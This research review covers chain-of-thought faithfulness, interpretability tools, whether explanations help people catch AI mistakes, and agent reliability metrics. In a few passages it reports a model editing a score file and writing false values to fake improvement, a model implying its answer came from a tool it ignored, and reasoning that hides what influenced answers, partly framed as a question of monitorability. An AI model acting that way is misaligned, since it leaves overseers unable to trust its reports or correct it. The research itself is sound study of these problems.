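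The other common method is to plant a hint. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced the answer and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint.

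The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises its results. Anthropic's researchers added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard tests. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Training that rewarded the models for correct results raised these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off.

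Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose makers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The 498 questions covered 57 academic subjects and graduate-level science. Some hints attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor or to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Others presented it as the answer an automatic grader would mark as correct, as part of the question's data or as the result of unauthorised access to the answer key. Young also moved the wrong answer to the first position, but this changed few of the models' answers.

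The written hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. For these figures, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. Young's second method accepted any text that matched certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three other language models.

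| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

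The two methods disagree most about the hint that gives a professor's opinion. If a model's reasoning mentions that opinion but presents the answer as the model's own conclusion, the key-phrase method would count it as faithful, while a judge looking for dependence on the hint could reject it. By the stricter measure, the models' reasoning most often left out the hints that resemble ordinary conversation. Few chatbot users claim to have stolen an answer key, but they regularly mention what an expert told them or what the chatbot said earlier.

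The percentages depend heavily on the test. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure for a model of the same name, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A model may also switch to the hinted option by coincidence, since its answers can vary from one run to the next. According to the title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), where and how a cue reaches the model also matter. Even so, a chain of thought is not a complete record, because every model that Young tested left out some of the hints that had changed its answers.

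Users who read only the final answer see even less. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this as evidence that the models systematically suppress the information. The gap may instead come from the prompt, which told the models to select exactly one answer, since a short reply has little room for reasons.

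#### What the hint tests leave open

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, from tests on three fairly small models, that reasoning can still be faithful when it leaves out the hint. A few paragraphs can't describe billions of computations, but they may correctly report some of the steps. That is a fair defence of the text as a partial record, but a partial record won't help a loan applicant much if it omits the step that decided the case.

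Hints are also artificial, and a model that doesn't mention a planted hint might still be open about everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for the same problem without planting hints. In 15 leading models of the time, it found reasoning that supported an answer the model was already biased towards, without mentioning the bias. Some cases could have arisen because a model recalled different facts on different occasions, but several lines of evidence suggested that the models were justifying their answers after the fact.

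A model's written reasoning can help people detect misbehaviour even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Relying on the reasoning to explain a single decision sets a harder standard, because the reasoning must be right about that decision, while a monitor only needs it to contain warning signs often enough.

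Companies publish too little for anyone to compare how faithfully current systems explain their reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but they test and report differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't include such tests systematically in its safety reports. Outsiders can provide some of the missing results, and one group has tested 18 leading models.

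AI models may also be writing out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the reasoning leaves no text, researchers have to look for it inside the model.

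### Studying a model's internal computations

A language model turns each fragment of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through a series of layers to choose the next fragment. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that stand for something a person can name, then alter a pattern and see whether the output changes as they expected. This method requires access to the activations and produces, at best, a diagram or description of part of how the model gets from input to output. So far, it is usable mainly by researchers and developers' safety teams.

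Anthropic's 2025 work shows how an explanation based on a model's internal activity can pass a test that written reasons can't. When Claude named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the researchers found a pattern of activity for "Texas" between the question and the answer, "Austin". They replaced it with the pattern for "California", and the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the model had used the intermediate step without writing it down.

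The same method can explain some errors, which a user could not do from the false answer alone. Anthropic found that Claude's default response to a question about a person was to say it lacked the information, and that a pattern for familiar names turned this default off. When the researchers activated that pattern artificially, the model stated quite consistently that an unknown man named Michael Batkin played chess. The model can also hallucinate in this way without any interference, when a name is familiar but it has no other information about the person.

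But even for a prompt of a few dozen words, a person needed several hours to make sense of the result, which captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Some of what the researchers saw may have come from their tools rather than the model.

#### Reading activations as words

Two methods from 2026 are quicker to use because they produce words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, describes two language models trained together. One describes an activation in text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from only that text. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description must have contained.

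The method helped explain a strange result in Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492, which gave the misleading impression that its answer came from the tool. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before the tool ran and then relied on its own result. A separate method of tracing the computation supported this.

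On a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, the trained pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8. This score measures how well activations can be rebuilt from their text descriptions, so it doesn't mean that the method explains 60–80% of what a model does. The descriptions also contain made-up details. One description, produced from a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions for several neighbouring words. They could check this only for claims about the input, which can be compared with the original text. For claims about what the model is computing, researchers have to look for support from other methods.

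The other method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). For every word in the model's vocabulary, it estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the chance that the model produces that word now or later. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averages this effect over a thousand prompts to capture what a pattern usually leads the model to say, rather than its role in one particular sentence. The lens returns a ranked list of words when applied to a new activation.

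When researchers asked a model how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, the lens's list of words included "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead of the system. While it wrote the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". A company could use such a signal to catch misconduct that is hidden from view in the written output.

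The patterns that the lens can read account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and hold only a few dozen concepts at a time. When the researchers removed these patterns, multi-step reasoning almost disappeared, but the model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. The lens can therefore show some of the steps behind a hard answer, but it misses most of the processing behind an easy one. In its basic form, it can only find concepts that match a single vocabulary entry, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Anthropic also doesn't know what determines which concepts appear in the patterns that the lens can read.

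#### How complete the accounts are

Estimates of how much of a language model researchers understand vary widely. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a model's individual units, its neurons, are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023, researchers found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model they studied.

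The essay describes itself as a working hypothesis, and other researchers were sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, according to a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. These figures probably measure different things. Someone could label most of a model's neurons without being able to explain how billions of interactions among them led it to refuse a particular loan.

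AI agents can help explain what the parts of a model do, but not yet reliably. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, note that researchers can now locate circuits, the groups of components behind a behaviour, largely automatically. Explaining what each component does still takes a lot of human work. They tested AI agents on this task using 84 small circuits. The researchers had partly built these circuits for the purpose, so they could specify most of the workings in advance. The agents formed hypotheses, tested them by intervening on the circuits, and often reached useful explanations. Checking those explanations remained the main obstacle, and for a commercial model nobody has a set of known correct explanations to check against.

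Two of the leading research groups have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues announced in December 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly. A year later Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, where full understanding of a model's mechanisms had been the main long-term goal. The team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding its causes. Investigators can do that with a partial account, as they did with Opus 4.6. When an early version of the model answered some English questions in Russian, descriptions of its activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. That led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the question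 had been translated into English but the answer had not.

#### What reaches the public

Members of the public can try some of these tools on open models, but not on the leading commercial ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and an interactive page for several open models. Anthropic did the same for the J-lens through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, added a demonstration of an improved version in October. Visitors can enter a sentence and see which words the lens finds at each layer. Interpreting the results still takes some training, and it is easy to read too much into a list such as "fake", "leverage" and "threat".

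Anthropic has used these methods in audits of Claude before release and published selected cases. It doesn't describe a version that would explain an individual answer to a customer. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because they don't have its activations, so they have to rely on what Anthropic reports about its internals. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, did reproduce some of the J-lens findings on an open model, which makes it less likely that they are specific to Claude or to Anthropic's tools.

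## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Researchers have long hoped that explanations would help people catch an AI system's mistakes, because bad reasoning can be easier to spot than a bad answer. For example, a loan officer can overrule a model's decision if the explanation shows that it refused an applicant over debts the applicant has since repaid, or accept the decision if the reasons seem sound. If this works, explanations should reduce overreliance without making people reject correct outputs.

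Most experiments on this question have found that explanations don't make people better at telling right AI outputs from wrong ones, and several have found that explanations make people worse at it. In these experiments, all participants see the same outputs, including some wrong ones, but only some participants get explanations.

### Readable models and missed mistakes

A model should be easiest to correct when people can read its rules, since the rules explain its predictions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula. The shorter version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

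The short formula helped people guess what the model would predict, but it didn't lead them to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, even though copying it would have improved their estimates. The experimenters also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because the formula didn't account for how unusual that combination is. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

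Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer did any harm. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants got a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The warning improved their estimates and removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. For a bank, this suggests that a note saying "few past applicants resemble this one" might help a loan officer more than the model's full list of points. However, the participants were members of the public working with one simple model, and a professional who used the same formula every day might learn not to be distracted by the numbers.

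### More agreement, right or wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a common flaw in earlier experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. The AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment, people judging the nutritional content of meals were right 46% of the time on their own and 74% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores.

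Suppose a bank's model is right about 90 of 100 applicants, and a loan officer accepts 80% of its scores without being able to tell correct scores from wrong ones. The officer accepts 72 correct scores and overrules two wrong ones, for 74 correct decisions. If the bank adds explanations and the officer accepts 90% of the scores, still unable to tell them apart, the total rises to 82. The higher total makes the explanations look helpful, even though the officer now catches only one of the model's ten mistakes instead of two.

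Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone in the main comparison saw the AI's answer and confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

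On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, and the AI scored 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed only its confidence and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its answer, which was not a significant difference. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average. The same happened with the law questions. Explanations that a person had written for the experiment did no better overall.

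The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most participants could see these mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

Language models can write much more fluent explanations than the highlighted words in these experiments, but these don't seem to help people tell right answers from wrong ones either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, and the increase came largely from cases where it was wrong. They were best at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones when they saw the prediction alone. This was an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

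*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they read its explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages, although their accuracy did not improve after the second. The explanation always came last, so some people may have made up their minds before reading it.

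### The cost of checking

People may fail to use explanations because checking them is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of accepting the AI's answer unchecked. Reading an argument for an answer in a comprehension test takes about as long as working out the answer, so the argument saves no time. On this view, explanations should help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

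Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the exit the AI had chosen. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the path, because following it is far quicker than solving the maze.

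The same path written out as directions ("left, up, right") helped no more than having no explanation, even in the largest mazes. Matching each word to a square was evidently too much trouble. Another version changed the colour of the path where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers. That group is tiny, but the result is consistent with the other findings. So is a study of 114 people, who accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

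These are the clearest successes for explanation in the experiments described here, and they depend on maze solutions being easy to check. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer is right, even if the AI didn't find the exit that way. Few high-stakes decisions come with a proof that anyone can check so easily.

A loan officer can quickly check part of a model's explanation. If the explanation lists large debts as the reason for a decision, the officer can compare the figure with the credit file and catch an out-of-date entry. The explanation would do little to reveal errors in the model itself, which the officer can't find by checking the file.

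### Explanations as a sign of competence

An explanation can impress people even when they can't check it or don't bother to. In a 1978 experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, though this didn't explain why the researcher needed to go first.

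Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group of ten saw no explanations, and none chose the salad. A second group saw empty explanations, such as that the recommendation was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and four chose it. A third group saw explanations that referred to calories, nutritional values and the app's own certainty, and four chose it there too. The two groups that saw explanations reported similar levels of trust, higher than the group that saw none.

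Each group had only ten people, so this result is only suggestive. The supposedly empty explanation also included a promise that the salad would give the best result, and some participants chose it for that reason. Other experiments have found the opposite. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised reported trust, and they lowered it for the most accurate system.

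These results are less contradictory if people treat an explanation as a sign of how competent the system is, because an explanation can then lower trust as well as raise it. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, whatever accuracy they had observed. People can therefore lose trust in a good system because its reasons look strange, or gain trust in a poor one because its reasons sound right.

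Language models make the second case more likely because they are very good at producing reasons that sound right. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems to people) from its faithfulness, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence. Such explanations can also be used to deceive people deliberately, as *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found.

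### What the averages show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with an AI's help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

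People's own skill at the task mattered much more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an AI that was right 73% of the time at two tasks. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. This is probably because people who know a subject can also tell when the AI is wrong.

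The experiments varied so much that some explanations may have helped and others harmed, which the average effect would not show. Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to test whether explanations work with some kinds of AI and not others. Most of the experiments were also done before chatbots were widely used, and about 85% of the results come from tasks in which people chose between fixed options.

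The review of trust, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), seems more favourable to explanation. It pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This correlation is weak, with explainability accounting for about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, and most of the systems were not language models.

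Even a strong correlation between explanations and trust wouldn't show that explanations help people rely on AI appropriately. The loan officer who went from accepting 80% of scores to accepting 90% would probably have reported more trust, while catching fewer mistakes. A good explanation of a bad model should make people trust the model less. If researchers studied as many bad models as good ones, explanations that worked perfectly could produce no correlation with trust.

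In individual experiments, explanations have both raised and lowered trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), every format tested, including rules, pictures and ordinary language, raised people's trust scores. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people trusted a system less when it explained its choices in full than when it gave no explanation. The system was trustworthy, so the full explanations made people's judgement of it less accurate. Shorter explanations of why it had chosen one action over another produced more trust than the full ones.

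People can make better decisions with an AI system they trust less. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment that made people think before they could rely on the AI, for example by making them wait for its explanation. This reduced overreliance, although people also followed correct advice less often. They performed best with the versions of the system that they liked and trusted least.

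### Explanations alongside evidence

In a fact-checking experiment from January 2026, people could check an AI's verdicts against evidence, which is more solid than the AI's own reasons. For *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, such as that a windmill never produces as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen.

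One group got an explanation of the verdict, which summarised the evidence for it. A second got an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out passages that agreed or conflicted with each other or with the claim. The third saw only the verdict and the percentage.

| Type of explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Difference (percentage points) | Participants who opened all the evidence |
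|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 | 55% |

People in every group could tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. People did slightly better with explanations of uncertainty, as Warren and colleagues had hoped, but so small a gap could easily be due to chance. Some participants found these explanations confusing.

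People given an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence, but they didn't accept significantly more wrong verdicts. The explanations quoted or summarised specific passages, which may have helped people find and check the relevant part faster. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." This fits the account based on the effort of checking, because an explanation can guide people to the evidence instead of replacing it when the documents are a click away.

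Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Those who used it more tended to trust the system less (a correlation of −0.29), while those who used the explanations more tended to trust it more (0.26). Both correlations are modest, and neither shows causation. Distrustful people may check the evidence more, or people may lose trust after checking it and finding mistakes. Warren and colleagues asked about trust after the task, in which half of the verdicts were wrong, so a fall in trust would have been reasonable.

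The experiment can't show how much the evidence improved decisions, because every group had it. People could also reject a verdict without finding the right answer, by asking for more research, and they had up to five minutes for each claim. A chatbot user in a hurry has less time and gets nothing useful from "do more research". But almost everyone opened some of the evidence, far more than in earlier experiments with links to outside pages.

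### Learning, appeals and finding faults

Experiments on reliance leave out several other uses of explanations, such as predicting where a model will fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose results are among the most discouraging, could read their model's formula, so they knew it would overprice an apartment with too many bathrooms. They invented the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this flaw. Seeing the same formula made participants miss the mistake, but the researchers had time to study the model and were looking for cases in which it would fail.

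Developers use explanations to find faults, which they can then correct for everyone. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of such work on language software, notes that explanations of low-quality models can lower people's trust by revealing the models' weaknesses. In one study it covers, trust recovered when people could give the system feedback. Explanations can also let policymakers check whether a model used in court relies on race or something that stands in for it. An experiment that scores individual decisions wouldn't detect either benefit.

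People may also learn from explanations and do better later without the AI's help. A pilot for the apartment study offers tentative evidence of this. Participants who had seen the two-factor formula began to make estimates closer to the model's predictions even before seeing those predictions, apparently because they had learned how it priced bathrooms and floor space. Whether this improves their estimates depends on how accurate the model is, since people can also learn its mistakes.

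Someone contesting a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, has only one file to check, knows most of the facts in it and has a strong reason to check them. The applicant only needs to judge whether the stated reason is true and fair, not whether the model is accurate in general. But unlike the path through a maze, this explanation has to be faithful to how the model reached its decision. Otherwise, the applicant may correct the wrong thing and be rejected again.

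## How consistently do AI systems behave, and how is that measured?

A loan officer who can't catch a model's mistakes from its explanations can still judge the model by its record. That record includes accuracy, or how often the model is right, and consistency, a word researchers use for several different things.

Consistency can mean giving the same result when someone repeats a request or rewords it without changing its meaning, keeping an answer when a user objects without offering a new reason, or treating similar people alike. A system may do well on one of these and badly on another. A bank's model might return the same score for the same file every day, yet score two equally dependable borrowers differently because of their postcodes. A chatbot might explain a lending rule correctly however the question is worded, but change its answer when the user replies, "I don't think that's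 right."

Researchers often measure calibration as well, which is the match between how confident a system claims to be and how often it succeeds.

### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable fragment, so the same question should get the same answer.

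AI models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, a setting that should in theory make their output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI lab Thinking Machines, describes a test in which the lab's researchers gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A small difference like this can change the rest of the response.

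The variation starts with rounding. Computers usually store these numbers in a format called floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits. As a result, the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the chip adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

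A chip that repeats exactly the same job adds the numbers in the same order, so rounding alone would not make answers vary. But a server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the additions. The answer one person gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fix increased the time for one job from 26 seconds to 42.

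Processing several requests together, called batching, can change a language model's answers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 choices of word fragment by a small model running one request at a time and in batches of 32. Only 62 choices (0.19%) changed, all where the two leading candidates were almost tied. None changed when the computer stored numbers with more digits, which roughly doubles the memory and computation required. But a long answer contains hundreds of choices, and 53.8% of answers to a set of maths problems differed somewhere when the model ran in batches. Extra training reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

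AI agents, which use a language model to take actions such as searching the web or issuing refunds, can vary in more ways. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that controlling a model's randomness can't stop a web page from changing or a connection from timing out. Small differences in text can also lead to different actions. Given the same complaint, a customer service agent might ask a question on one run and pass the case to a human on another.

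A model's answers can differ depending on how people access it. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compares answers to the same health questions through different access routes. For GPT-5.4, the share of answers with a disclaimer differed by 17.3 percentage points between two routes. An auditor who tests only one route may miss how the model responds to patients who use another.

### Measuring repeated runs

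Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a score for how often an agent gets the same outcome when it repeats a task. They run each task several times and call the share of successful runs p. The score is then:

Outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, p is 0.8. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, and squaring that gives 0.36.

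| Successes in five runs | p | Outcome consistency for the task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent. The researchers chose this deliberately, to measure consistency separately from accuracy and because developers can more easily find and fix failures that always occur on the same tasks. But the score needs to be read alongside accuracy. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the same team publishes its results, the least accurate of 15 agents succeeded 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent that succeeded 71.1% of the time scored 0.71.

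The formula corrects an earlier version of the paper, which gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, so four successes in five runs scored the same as three. The new score is slightly too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 over five runs, because its results would sometimes match by chance and five results can't split evenly.

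Another way to measure consistency across repeated runs is to compare how often an agent succeeds at least once with how often it succeeds every time. Suppose an agent runs five times, with an independent 90% chance of success on each run. The chance that it fails all five times is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, so it succeeds at least once 99.999% of the time. The chance that it succeeds all five times is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. One success is enough for a programmer who can test five attempts and keep the best one, but a company that lets an agent handle five refunds without checking them needs all five to be handled correctly.

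The two figures differ because these failures occur on different tasks each time. If an agent always succeeded on the same 90% of tasks and always failed on the rest, both figures would be 90%.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers group a system's outputs by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. Suppose a bank's model states 90% confidence in its predictions for 50 applicants, and 40 of those predictions are correct. It states 60% confidence for another 50, and 30 are correct. The gap is ten percentage points in the first group and zero in the second, so the average gap is five points, or 0.05. Rabanser and colleagues subtract this average from 1, so the model would score 0.95.

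Good calibration lets a bank set sensible rules, such as sending every decision below 80% confidence to a person. But a model that reported 70% confidence for every applicant, and was right about 70% of them, would be perfectly calibrated without helping the loan officer choose which decisions to check. The researchers therefore also measure discrimination, here meaning how well confidence separates successes from failures. They compare every success with every failure and calculate how often the success had the higher confidence. A score of 1 means it always did, and random guessing would score 0.5.

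### Reliability has risen less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information online and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors.

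Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported that setting. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each task, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%. The agents rated their own confidence after each task, and a language model checked the customer service conversations for violations such as wrong refunds or unauthorised changes to bookings.

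Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Overall reliability is the average of scores for consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and the quality of the agents' confidence ratings. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke the airline's rules less often. Consistency from run to run hardly improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

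Better calibration didn't always make failures easier to identify. Discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, discrimination scores range from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.75.

The agents handled tool failures better than reworded tasks. According to the tracker, eight of the 15 lost essentially no accuracy when tools failed. Every agent lost accuracy when the task was reworded, by 4% to 24% of its original level. Customers would have trouble with such an agent because they can't know which wording will work.

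Consistency needs separate attention from accuracy, because two agents with the same accuracy can still differ greatly if one fails on a known set of tasks and the other fails unpredictably. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system that was always right would also be consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect.

However, the flat trend in consistency may partly come from the formula used to score it. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds half the time has become more useful, but its consistency score for that task has fallen from 1 to nearly 0. The tracker's lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, is for an agent with 50.3% accuracy. Some newer models may be inconsistent on tasks that older models never solved.

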